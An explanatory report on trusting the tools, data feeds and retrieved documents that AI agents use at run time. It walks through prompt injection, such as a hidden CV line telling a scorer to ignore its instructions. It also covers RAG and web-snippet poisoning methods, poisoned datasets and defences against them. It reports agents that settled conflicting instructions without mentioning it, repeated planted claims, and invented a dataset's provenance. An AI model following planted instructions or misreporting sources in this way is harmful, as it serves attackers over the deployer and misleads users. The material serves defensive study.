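# Trusting the external tools and live data feeds an AI agent uses at run time

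## What an AI agent takes in from outside while it runs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that takes in inputs from its environment, keeps track of its state between turns, makes and carries out plans, and changes its surroundings by calling tools or messaging other agents. The tools are ordinary software, such as a search engine, a database, a payment service, or a feed of market prices. Someone other than the agent's owner usually runs at least some of them.

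The deployer is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. A supplier is whoever operates a tool, web page, database or data feed that the agent uses. Suppliers can change what they offer at any time, even between two steps of the same task, so the deployer has to decide how to check a supplier before the agent relies on it and how to monitor it afterwards.

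### One order of diesel

An imaginary haulage company has an agent that must buy 30,000 litres of diesel this week from the cheapest reliable dealer, paying no more than five percent above the market price. Purchasing agents and market data that agents can use both already exist. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) describes companies giving agents a budget and rules and letting them choose which software to buy. S&P Global's *What is AI in energy markets?* advertises commodity data, including data on refined fuels, that customers can connect directly to their own agents.

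A language model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which names a tool and the values to pass to it. The program around the model, called the client, sends the call to the tool and adds the reply to the context, the text from which the model produces its next step. The agent gets all its new information during the task this way.

| Step | What enters the context | Who controls it |
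|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Standing instructions, the request, the names and descriptions of the tools | The company writes the instructions and the request; the operator of each tool writes its description |
| Reading the price feed | A number, a currency, a time | The data vendor, and behind it the traders whose deals the vendor reports |
| Searching the web | A ranked list of links, then the text of the pages the agent opens | The search company ranks; dealers write their own pages; strangers write the reviews |
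| Querying the company database | Approved dealers, past orders, old quotations | The company, although dealers wrote the quotations |
| Placing the order | A confirmation with a price and a delivery date | The operator of the ordering service |

The company's database is mostly safe, but it can contain text that outsiders wrote. Agents often search stored documents by retrieval, in which software compares the question with the stored passages, picks out those closest in meaning and pastes them into the context. The retrieved passages can include a quotation that a dealer emailed last spring alongside the company's own purchasing policy.

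A single wrong number in the price feed can make the agent overpay. Suppose the agent may pay up to 5% above the feed price, and diesel trades at €0.80 a litre, so the limit should be €0.84. If the feed returns €0.90 instead, the limit rises to €0.945, and the agent can accept a dealer's price of €0.93. On 30,000 litres, the company then pays €2,700 more than the correct limit allows, even though the agent
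applied the rule correctly to the price it received.

### Tool servers and tool definitions

Much of this traffic can run over one common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to figures the project published with its 28 July 2026 release (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

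A tool server is a program that offers functions to an agent, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The client sends a "tools/list" request to get definitions of the available tools and a "tools/call" request to run one. Under the MCP specification for tools, each definition has a name and a formal pattern for the inputs. It can also include a plain-language description, a pattern for the outputs and annotations about how the tool behaves. The model reads these definitions to choose a tool. For the ordering tool, the description might be "Places a fuel order and returns a confirmation number". The server's operator writes that sentence, and no step in the protocol checks it against what the code does. Clients must treat the annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so the deployer still has to decide which servers to trust. Chu describes a malicious tool server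 that the agent cannot distinguish from a legitimate one.

Before July 2026, the client and server opened a session with a handshake. The current version of the protocol has neither. The client requests the tool list when it needs it and may keep a copy. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog adds a freshness hint, which the server attaches to each list to indicate how many milliseconds a copy stays good. The list may change, and a client must subscribe to be notified of changes. A server that supports these notifications "should" send them, which in technical standards means that sending them is recommended but not required.

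Even a prompt change notice covers only the list of tools. An operator can rewrite the code behind an unchanged definition, or replace the data it draws on, without having to notify anyone, and the standard fields of a definition include neither a version number nor a fingerprint of the code. A tool's name doesn't uniquely identify it either, because two servers can each provide a tool called "search". Clients should not use server names to tell the servers apart, because those may also be the same.

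### Why a model can take data for instructions

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions in a web page, a document or a tool's output as though the user or the deployer had written them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. A fuel dealer could similarly hide a line on a web page with instructions for any AI buyer that opens it.

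Older technologies also mixed commands with data, and engineers fixed the problem. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that the fix was a signalling system that moved the commands to a separate channel and became standard in the 1980s. Databases suffered from SQL injection, in which text that a visitor typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers stopped it with parameterised queries, which prevent the database engine from interpreting the visitor's text as a command. David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and at that level there is no distinction between instructions and data.

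Developers try to separate standing instructions, user messages and tool replies by giving each a distinct role label and training models to prioritize them in that order. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities (2026)*, labels, delimiters and warnings are useful but do not amount to a hard security boundary.

How well a model separates tool output from user messages depends on the model and the text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put identical passages of neutral web text under different role labels, so that only the label varied, and trained simple classifiers to identify the label from the model's internal activity. The researchers then gave the models text written like a user's message but labelled as tool output. If the models had relied on the label, the classifiers would have identified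 almost all of this text as tool output. For three of the models, the classifiers instead gave a probability of roughly 79 to 88 percent that it was user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where the classifiers found the least confusion between roles and 70 percent of the time where they found the most.

The same study tested models from 2025, and all but one followed a plain command hidden in a web page no more than 2 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised familiar attacks and were not identifying the source of the command. A more elaborate attack on the same task succeeded 56 to 70 percent of the time, which fits that suspicion.

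Text from a tool can override the user's instructions even when it isn't hostile. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) harmless instructions that contradicted each other, for instance on how to capitalise the field names in a file. When the user's instruction conflicted with one in a tool's reply and the model followed one of the two, it followed the user's about 53 to 79 percent of the time. Following the tool may sometimes have been defensible, since the tool read a configuration file, which is a sensible place to find a naming rule. The one-line instructions also only loosely resemble real work. It is harder to excuse how rarely the models mentioned the conflict. At most 2.92 percent of the replies that settled a conflict between two instructions flagged it or hedged, so a deployer who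 read only the answers would seldom learn that the model had made a choice.

David C calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it acts with its owner's authority and a stranger can persuade it to use that authority for someone else. The purchasing agent has authority to spend the company's money, and it can't protect itself by refusing outside text because it needs that text to learn the price of diesel and who sells it. In *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue more generally that agents have to observe untrusted sources to be useful at all.

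### Dependencies chosen in advance and dependencies picked up on the way

Software has long relied on parts that other people made, but an agent's parts are chosen later, often by a model. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with traditional programs in this respect. Developers of a traditional program declare the libraries it needs, settle on particular versions when they build or deploy it (a lock file records the choice), and can inspect each library before anything runs. An agent depends on retrieved data, tools and APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), which it assembles during a task.

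Jiang and colleagues describe further differences between traditional software and agents. Supplies for a traditional program flow one way, from maker to user, but an agent's can circulate, because text that one agent writes into a shared document may end up in another agent's context. Attackers of traditional software look for flaws in code, whereas a well-placed sentence can be enough to attack an agent, because the attack works through the meaning of the text. Traditional developers also have a known vendor to vet, while an agent uses whatever sources it comes across.

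The paper's example is an AI travel agent that has to book a flight and a hotel for a conference in Berlin. While searching for hotels, it reads a blog post about a corporate discount available through an outside API. To claim the discount, it downloads and runs a code library that the post recommends. Nobody at the company had heard of the blog or the library when they approved the agent. One supplier's text led the agent to the next supplier, and a dealer's web page could lead the purchasing agent to an unfamiliar ordering service in the same way.

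The comparison is a synthesis of earlier work, not based on measurements, and real systems divide less neatly. A shop's website that fetches exchange rates depends on a live feed as much as any agent does. But a programmer chose that feed and wrote the code that handles its replies, so a strange reply is likely to cause an error, whereas an agent might respond to one by making a new plan. The deployer partly controls how far an agent departs from the traditional case. A purchasing agent that has four approved tool servers and cannot add more is much closer to the shop's website than to the traveller in Berlin, although the set of web pages it reads is still not fixed in advance.

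A company's existing inventories list software packages, so they will not capture all of this. *AgentFlow (2026)* proposes that an agent's inventory also record which agents can call which tools and which resources those tools can reach. Even that inventory could miss a change to a tool's description, which alters what the agent does without changing any code or package version. According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime (2026)*, no conventional supply-chain tool checks these descriptions.

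### Six things to ask of an answer

"Can the agent trust this feed?" is too broad a question to check. It divides into six narrower questions, and an answer from the feed can pass some and fail others.

| Property | Question | How it could fail in the diesel order |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who sent it? | A look-alike server sent the price |
| Integrity | Did anyone alter it? | Someone changed 0.80 to 0.90 on the way |
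| Freshness | Is it current? | The price is last Thursday's |
| Continuity | Does the service still work as it did when the deployer approved it? | The vendor now includes tax in its prices |
| Completeness | Did the supplier leave anything out? | The search results omit the cheapest dealer |
| Truth | Is it so? | The vendor reports 0.90 and diesel trades at 0.80 |

A client can use a digital signature to check a message's origin and integrity, but checking whether the price in it is true requires information about the diesel market from outside the message. Suppose an employee of the data vendor mistypes the price, and the vendor signs it and sends it out. The signature proves that the vendor sent the number and that nobody altered it, but the agent still receives a false price. Schneier and Raghavan ask "How do you sign semantics?" and observe that a model can verify a tool's syntax but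 not its meaning. MCP's optional output patterns have the same limit. A client can use them to check that the price field contains a number, but not whether that number should be 0.80 or 0.90.

Checking the other properties requires comparing the answer with something outside it. To check freshness, the agent needs a clock and a time stamp it has reason to believe. To check continuity, it needs a record of how the service used to behave, and even that is awkward to use for a live data feed, because a price, for example, is supposed to differ from yesterday's. Omissions also can't be detected from the answer alone. If a list includes only eleven of twelve dealers, the agent can't tell from the list that one is missing.

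### Where the trouble comes from

An outsider can plant content without controlling any supplier, by posting a false review, hiding a line in a web page or mailing in a doctored quotation that the company then files. Checks on the identity of the site or database still pass, because it delivers exactly what it holds. Jiang and colleagues focus on attackers like these, who work through what the agent reads and leave the model and its hosting alone, and on attackers who publish deceptive tools. They use the term "runtime suppliers" only for these hostile sources, although most of the suppliers a deployer has to think about are not hostile.

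Attackers sometimes take over an honest supplier's systems. They can then send prices from a data vendor's own address, under its name and quite possibly with its signature. A check of origin will confirm that the prices came from the vendor, even though the attacker chose them.

A supplier may also change its service without notice and without ill will. For example, the vendor might start adding tax to its prices, or the ordering service might start reading quantities as gallons. Replies still arrive in the expected format, and the agent keeps using them. Even a careful supplier may make such a change, because it may consider the change an improvement.

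A supplier may also gain by misleading the agent. An ordering service that earns a larger commission from some dealers than from others has a reason to list those dealers first or leave out their rivals. It can do this without a break-in or a forged message, and its answers can be authentic, unaltered and up to date. If the list has been biased from the start, comparing the service with the version the deployer originally approved will show no difference.

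## What tests and multiple sources can prove about an outside supplier

### The oracle problem

The purchasing agent can only learn about the diesel market from other people's reports. Programmers who work on blockchains have struggled with the same limitation for about fifteen years. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and agree on without a central authority. A program stored on one can verify every payment in that record, but it cannot determine the price of oil or whether a parcel arrived without an outside supplier of such facts, which engineers call an oracle.

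*Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) describes the oracle problem as a contradiction, because people build blockchains to avoid having to trust anyone and then have to trust the oracle that supplies outside data. One early service, Oraclize, attached a cryptographic proof of its data's origin and integrity. The proof couldn't show that the data was true, just as the vendor's signature couldn't show that a mistyped price was correct. Another project, Orisi, asked several reporters so that no single one could determine the answer. The reporters could still collude, and because they were anonymous, one person could pose as several of them (a Sybil attack). Manipulated oracles have since cost users of decentralised finance (lending and trading run by blockchain programs) billions of dollars.

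All of this applies beyond blockchains. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) gives the example of a broken sensor, where a system that records the readings may be unable to tell that they are false. Unlike a blockchain, an agent's deployer can make some observations of its own, for example by telephoning a dealer. It can use these to test a supplier, or it can compare several suppliers. There are exact results on how much it learns either way, but they rest on assumptions that a real supplier may break.

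### How many checks are enough

Suppose a price feed falsifies one answer in 1,000, at random, and the deployer can find the right answer to any query it checks. A single check misses the problem with probability 0.999, and m independent checks all miss it with probability 0.999^m. The chance of catching at least one false answer is therefore 1 − 0.999^m.

| Checks | Chance of catching at least one false answer |
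|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 2,995 | 95% |
| 4,603 | 99% |

The 95% figure comes from solving 0.999^m = 0.05, which gives m = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 2,994.2, so the deployer needs 2,995 checks. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed is three divided by the rate of falsification, so a feed that falsifies one answer in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A haulage company that checked only its own weekly orders would need more than 57 years to reach 2,995. A clean run of that length shows that a feed which falsified at least one answer in 1,000 would probably have failed, but it doesn't rule out rarer falsification. Recognising that a different tool is now answering is a separate problem that needs its own queries.

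The formula also assumes that false answers are randomly distributed among the queries the deployer checks. A dishonest vendor could falsify prices only for the account that places orders, while the deployer tests from another account. None of those tests would find the false prices, however many the deployer ran. Tests also can't catch a feed that starts returning false data after they end. Deployers can reduce this problem by checking a random sample of the agent's real queries, which the supplier can't distinguish from the rest, but the sample is very unlikely to include false answers triggered only by a condition that almost never occurs in real use.

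A tool can do harm that doesn't show in its answers. For example, two currency converters could return the same correct results for every query while one of them also sends a copy of each invoice to a stranger. A test that looks only at the answers can't tell the two apart. The deployer has to observe something else, such as the tool's network traffic, and it usually can't do that if the tool runs on the supplier's machines.

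### The median of several feeds

Comparing suppliers gives a stronger guarantee, and the deployer doesn't need to know the right answer. *DORA* (Chakka, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) proves this for networks of price oracles. If the deployer queries 2f + 1 feeds and at most f of them are wrong, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest values, however the wrong feeds fail and even if they collude.

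If only f of the 2f + 1 feeds are wrong, the median lies within the range of the honest values. When the values are sorted, the median is number f + 1, so f + 1 values, including the median itself, are at least as high as the median. If the median were above every honest value, those f + 1 values would all have to come from wrong feeds, but only f feeds are wrong. The same argument in reverse shows that the median can't be below every honest value.

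With five feeds, f is 2. Suppose three honest feeds report €0.79, €0.80 and €0.81 a litre, while two false ones report €0.95 and €1.20. The median is €0.81 and the mean is €0.91. The attacker could raise the mean without limit by replacing €1.20 with a larger number, but this wouldn't change the median. The attacker can still choose where in the honest range the median falls. For example, two false prices below €0.79 would make it €0.79.

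A feed that doesn't reply in time also counts as wrong. If honest feeds may also be slow, Chakka and colleagues recommend contacting 3f + 1 feeds to tolerate f wrong ones, and proceeding once 2f + 1 have answered. Tolerating two wrong feeds therefore requires contacting seven.

The guarantee is less useful when honest values are further apart. *Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (2025) also promises only a price within the honest range, since honest participants may receive different prices from their sources. For Bitcoin, that range is usually narrow. Chakka and colleagues simulated their protocol on prices from seven exchanges over 30 days, including the collapse of the exchange FTX. In 99 percent of rounds, a majority of reports lay within $53 of one another, at an average price of about $19,605. Another protocol, *Delphi* (2024),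 is nevertheless designed to handle honest reports as much as $2,000 apart.

Stale feeds also count towards f, the number of wrong feeds the median can tolerate. If diesel jumps from €0.80 to €0.90 at noon and three of the five feeds update only at midnight, the median stays at €0.80 all afternoon and the two correct feeds look like outliers. Caldarelli similarly objects to averaging prices over time, a common defence against sudden false readings, because an outlier isn't necessarily wrong.

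### Feeds that share a source

Suppose three of the five feeds resell prices from one wholesaler, and a fault at the wholesaler turns €0.80 into €0.90. The deployer receives €0.79, €0.81, €0.90, €0.90 and €0.90. The median is €0.90, well outside the honest range. The theorem doesn't apply, because one fault has produced three wrong feeds and the deployer had allowed for only two. If the deployer knew about the arrangement, it could count the wholesaler once and take the median of €0.79, €0.81 and €0.90, which is €0.81. It would then have three sources and protection against one fault.

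Using several sources protects less against error when their errors share a cause. If each of three independent sources is wrong 5% of the time, at least two are wrong together with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. If all their errors have one cause, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, so three sources are no better than one. Even if a common cause makes all three wrong only 1% of the time and the rest of each source's 5% is independent, the majority is wrong about 1.5% of the time, twice as often as with full independence.

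A deployer needs to know where its suppliers get their data. *DeFi-ning DeFi* (2021) recommends that oracles be independent enough for one to malfunction without affecting the others, and that each publish its data sources. In the survey in *How DeFi Protocols Choose Oracle Providers* (2025), respondents commonly used several providers, often to avoid relying on a single data source, but only slightly more than 60 percent knew who the data reporters were.

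When sources copy from one another, the majority can be wrong. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) examined 2011 stock data from 55 websites and flight data from 38. Only 70 percent of the correct values came from more than half of the sources, and for more than 10 percent, at least as many sources gave the same wrong value. Some sites shared data, which was often of low quality. Software that combined the sources in more sophisticated ways found the correct value 96 percent of the time on average, but wrong information about which sites copied from which could make it less accurate. The answer key for stocks was itself a vote among five popular financial sites, so an error common to those five would have counted as correct. The data are too old to show how common copying is today.

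Nearly half of the inconsistencies came from ambiguity rather than mistakes, as when two sites use the same label for different things. A deployer has the same problem if it takes the median of diesel prices when some include tax and others don't, even if every vendor is honest.

### From prices to passages of text

Web pages can't be sorted the way prices can, but *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of a majority to text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers questions from retrieved passages. It normally reads them all together, so one malicious passage can affect how it uses the others. The paper's method, RobustRAG, has the model answer the question once from each passage alone. A program then counts how many answers contain each keyword and discards the rare keywords. The model writes a final answer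 from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

With ten answers and the default settings for short questions, the program keeps a keyword only if it appears in at least two of them. One planted passage can add each word only once, so the program discards a false name that appears nowhere else. But if exactly one honest answer contains a word, the attacker can get it kept by repeating it. To certify a question, the program therefore tries every combination of these borderline words, has the model answer from each, and records the worst result. If that result is correct, no text in the planted passage can make the final answer wrong, even if the attacker knows the whole system.

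Clean accuracy is the share of questions a system answers correctly when nobody attacks. Certified accuracy is the share it is guaranteed to answer correctly whatever the attacker writes. On 100 questions from RealtimeQA, using the small model Mistral-7B, RobustRAG had a clean accuracy of 71 percent and a certified accuracy of 38 percent with one passage in ten corrupted. Ordinary RAG had a clean accuracy of 69 percent and no certified accuracy. On the Natural Questions set, RobustRAG's figures were 61 and 26 percent. Certified accuracy is a guaranteed minimum, and RobustRAG scored higher, at 72 percent, against the two real attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried on RealtimeQA.

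The certificate is less useful for a live agent than these numbers suggest. The evaluator needs the untouched passages and the correct answer to compute it, so the certificate measures performance on a test set and can't guarantee that the answer to a new query is right. It also doesn't account for honest mistakes in the untouched passages. Isolating passages lowers accuracy when the answer is spread over several pages, such as a price on one and a delivery charge on another. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) retested RobustRAG on HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining documents. With Mistral-7B and no attack, RobustRAG scored 57 percent, against 73 percent for ordinary RAG.

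*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) loses less information by keeping whole passages. A second model marks which of the separate answers conflict, and the program keeps the largest set of passages that don't conflict, breaking ties in favour of pages the search engine ranked higher. The main proof holds when at most a fifth of the passages are corrupt and the contradiction detector makes few errors. The method favours highly ranked pages because search engines have spent two decades fighting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues instead assume that the attacker can choose its own rank, which seems safer in a search for fuel dealers, who all have a commercial reason to climb the rankings.

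### What PRA-RAG bounds

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the majority principle to embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages of similar meaning close together. The system retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible groups of three and computes an embedding for each group. It then looks for the smallest ball that is centred on one group's embedding and contains more than half of the 56 embeddings. The model receives a weighted average of the embeddings of the three passages in that central group.

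The proof limits how far an attacker can move that centre. Any two balls that each contain more than half of the groups must share at least one group, so the distance between their centres can't exceed the sum of their radii. This bound is an angle between two embeddings, and the proof doesn't connect a small angle with a correct answer. The bound is also large, averaging 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees) for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions with one poisoned passage.

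PRA-RAG therefore has no certified accuracy to compare with RobustRAG's 26 percent on the same question set. It did well in tests, with 60 percent accuracy without an attack, 62 percent under attack, and an attack success rate of 1 percent. But the results under attack cover only the attacks that Tan and colleagues tried, and a cleverer attacker might do better.

The guarantee also fails at low poisoning rates, because it requires more than half of the groups to contain no poisoned passage. With one poisoned passage in eight, which is what the paper's default "20%" rate means after rounding down, 35 of the 56 groups are clean. With two, only 20 are, so the condition fails even though three quarters of the passages are clean. The proof also assumes that every group with a poisoned passage lies measurably apart from the clean cluster, and it relies on this to conclude that the centre is a clean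 group. A page that copies a clean one and changes only the price could well violate that assumption.

### When the planted passages are the majority

RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when five of the ten passages are corrupt. Beyond that point, a majority rule can help the attacker, because the honest passages become the outliers that it removes. Quan and colleagues tested how RAGSentinel performs as the share of poisoned passages approaches half. RAGSentinel drops passages that shift a separate model's internal state in an unusual direction, and its proof also requires an honest majority. With one or two poisoned passages in ten, the attack success rate stayed below 14 percent. From about four, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one, and with five, its accuracy on Natural Questions was 31 percent. These experiments used small models. A stronger model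 might recognise a false claim from its own knowledge, but that knowledge would not include live data such as this morning's diesel price.

An attacker may need far fewer than five passages because, as Xiang and colleagues point out, only useful honest passages count against the malicious ones. If ten search results include two pages that give a small dealer's prices and eight that only mention the dealer, three planted pages are enough to outnumber the useful ones. The methods also count passages rather than authors, so one person with three websites gets three votes, as the wholesaler did, unless the deployer can find out that the sites have the same owner.

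## Experiments with poisoned documents and datasets

The proofs about passages of text assume a given number of planted passages and establish the most harm they can do. They don't show how hard it is to get planted text in front of an agent, or how often it misleads an agent that reads it. Researchers have measured both by planting text and data themselves, usually in copies of databases or in search results they intercepted, so that no real user would see the planted material.

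### Getting a text retrieved and believed

Most later work builds on *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in February 2024. The paper describes an attack that plants texts in a RAG system's database. A planted text must meet a retrieval condition, meaning the system retrieves it for the attacker's chosen question, and a generation condition, meaning the model gives the attacker's answer after reading it.

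Zou and colleagues wrote each text in two parts, one for each condition. To get the text retrieved, an attacker who knows nothing about the software can copy the question, since few texts would match it more closely in meaning. The second part is a short passage that would lead a model to the false answer if it read nothing else. An attacker targeting the haulage company might write "Who sells the cheapest diesel in Antwerp?" and follow it with a paragraph praising one dealer.

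An attack that placed five poisoned texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones succeeded on 97 percent of the target questions from the Natural Questions set. The attacker needed no access to the model. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricts the attacker to one text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks.

The attacker must know the question and be able to write to the database. To support the second assumption, Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents. A stranger would find it harder to write to the haulage company's own records, although a dealer who emails a quotation adds to them. Anyone can publish on the open web, but a new page may never appear in the agent's search results.

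### Pages that keep coming back

A deep-research agent takes one question, runs many web searches of its own and writes a report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that for many topics the searches keep returning the same few pages, and that anyone can add text to some of them. A single page could therefore affect the report even though the agent runs many searches and an attacker can't predict them.

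Three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, received 176 questions. The questions fell into 11 clusters, each with different phrasings of one topic, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription or finding Mexican food in Austin. Between 17 and 23 percent of the web addresses the systems retrieved were on platforms where users write the content, mostly Reddit.

To find the pages most worth attacking, Zhang and colleagues defined a page's recurrence within a cluster:

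recurrence = (questions for which the agent retrieved the page) ÷ (questions in the cluster)

OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison cluster. For each of the three systems, at least 10 of the 11 clusters had a user-written page that was retrieved for two or more questions. The agents word their searches differently, but a popular thread about cancelling a subscription is relevant however the question is phrased. Questions about weight-loss supplements produced almost no recurring user-written pages, perhaps because health authorities' websites dominate those results. Where such pages exist, an attacker who knows only the topic can add a comment to one that search engines already rank highly.

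Zhang and colleagues used their software, GEOSTORM, to alter search results without posting anything on the live web. GEOSTORM sat between the agent and the search engine. Only when the results included the chosen page did it add about 13 words to the page's snippet, the extract of roughly 25 words that accompanies a search result. The three systems receive only the snippet for Reddit pages, because Reddit blocks simple requests for the full page. In one trial, 12 added words recommended Sol Azteca, a restaurant in Austin that doesn't exist, and Co-STORM's report then called it "highly recommended".

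The results for one altered page per cluster were as follows.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the search returned the altered snippet | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Reports naming the fictional product or service, among those runs only | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Reports naming it, among all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The last row is the product of the first two and gives the share of all runs in which the report mentioned the planted text, 22–37 percent. Altering three pages per cluster raised that share to 33–46 percent. The paper's abstract gives 38–51 percent as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but those figures come from the middle row, which counts mentions only in runs where the search returned the altered snippet.

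The set-up helped the attacker in two ways. Zhang and colleagues chose each page by looking at what the same agents had retrieved for the same questions, which a real attacker could only approximate. They also put the planted words in the snippet, whereas a real search engine selects which part of a page to show. A second test removed the second advantage by giving the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 planted words at the end. Diluting the planted text in this way weakened the attack but did not stop it. With three altered threads per cluster, the reports named the fictional product in 30 to 53 percent of the runs where the search returned an altered thread, and in 18 to 31 percent of all runs.

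GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote all these reports, and a stronger model might repeat less of the planted text. Even GPT-4o-mini seemed to filter out some topics more than others. When the search returned the planted text, the reports mentioned a fake roadside-assistance service 45 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the system, and a fake cryptocurrency investment 0 to 30 percent of the time.

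Zhang and colleagues couldn't intercept the searches of commercial products, so they counted only the products' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1 percent of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 percent (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI Deep Research. A system may read pages that it doesn't cite, so neither figure measures full exposure to user-written pages. Still, the gap suggests that a deployer's risk depends a good deal on which product it buys.

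### Blocking and filtering

The simplest defence is to drop all results from the affected platforms. This stops the attack on those pages, but Zhang and colleagues object that it also makes the reports worse. The loss they measured was small. Blocking eight platforms for Co-STORM lowered the average quality score, which another model assigned, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and citations per report from 14.9 to 12.9. They argue that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and would barely change if reports lost first-hand experience. They may be right, in which case it is unknown how much blocking harms the reports.

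For some tasks it's probably low. A haulage company's purchasing agent, for example, can buy diesel without reading Reddit. But a list of blocked platforms doesn't cover small forums or the dealers' own websites, and the agent needs the dealers' websites.

Filters that inspect the text did badly. One common filter discards text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, found that such a filter catches the garbled strings that some automated attacks produce but misses fluent text. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the planted snippets had lower perplexity on average than the genuine ones, so the filter would have discarded real users' comments first. The best of three detectors scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

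Comparing a poisoned report with a clean report on the same question didn't help either, since one extra recommendation barely changes the text, and a deployer wouldn't have the clean report anyway. The remaining option is to have a language model screen each snippet before the agent reads it. Zhang and colleagues calculated that screening only the user-written snippets would add 7 to 11 percent to the number of model calls, but they don't estimate how many planted snippets it would catch. Their experiments therefore don't fully support their conclusion that no defence works without a loss of quality.

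### Datasets with false numbers

False numbers, like false sentences, can mislead an agent. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) asked three agents to research five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models are much stronger than the one in the deep-research tests.

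For each topic, the researchers copied a public dataset, altered it to support a false conclusion and added a README, a text file that describes the data. For example, the real records of traffic stops in Philadelphia ended in mid-2018, and the altered copy added invented stops up to the end of 2024. Each dataset had two versions that supported opposite conclusions, and the agents could find only one version at a time. None of the prompts mentioned a dataset. The experiment had 450 runs, covering three agents, five topics, two versions of each dataset, three wordings of the prompt and five repetitions of each combination.

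The agents retrieved the poisoned dataset in 84.22 percent of runs. The attack fully succeeded in 49.56 percent, meaning the agent included false statistics or conclusions in its findings without any caveat. The agents flagged a problem with the data in 27 of the 450 runs (6 percent), and they suspected deliberate manipulation rather than an honest mistake in only four of those. The rate of full success ranged from 31 percent for Codex to 62 percent for Gemini. The two opposite versions worked about equally well, so the agents weren't just accepting data that fitted what they already believed.

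Having the genuine data as well didn't always help. Some agents that retrieved both datasets questioned the genuine one's methods because the poisoned copy's README contained criticisms of those methods. One agent described the poisoned dataset as pre-registered, meaning that its makers had published their plan before collecting the data, although nothing in the files indicated this.

A longer prompt that asked for critical analysis reduced the share of runs with a false conclusion from 61 to 27 percent. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute a large part of this drop to agents never downloading the dataset. But retrieval fell only from 91 to 77 percent, and among the runs that retrieved the data, false conclusions still fell from about 68 to 35 percent. The agents often dropped the data because it didn't suit the methods the prompt called for. They hardly ever recognised it as poisoned, and the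 critical prompt did not reliably improve detection.

The retrieval figure is the least certain of these results. To keep false data off the public internet, the researchers used private repositories and gave the agents a special search tool, with instructions to try it first. The tool returned the hosting platforms' own search results, so the poisoned dataset had to compete with others. Still, an agent that searches the open web in its own way might find it less often.

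### The five-check audit

In a second set of 450 runs, Gyevnár and colleagues tried two defences that anyone can add to a prompt. One told the agent to act as a rigorous and honest scientist. The other added an audit with five checks:

- whether credible papers use the dataset
- how many downloads, stars or citations it has
- whether simple statistics show anything odd, such as impossible values
- whether it agrees with other datasets on the same topic
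- whether someone may have manipulated it on purpose

| | No defence | Scientist persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the poisoned data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| Agent flagged the poisoning | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |
| Attack succeeded at least partly | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |

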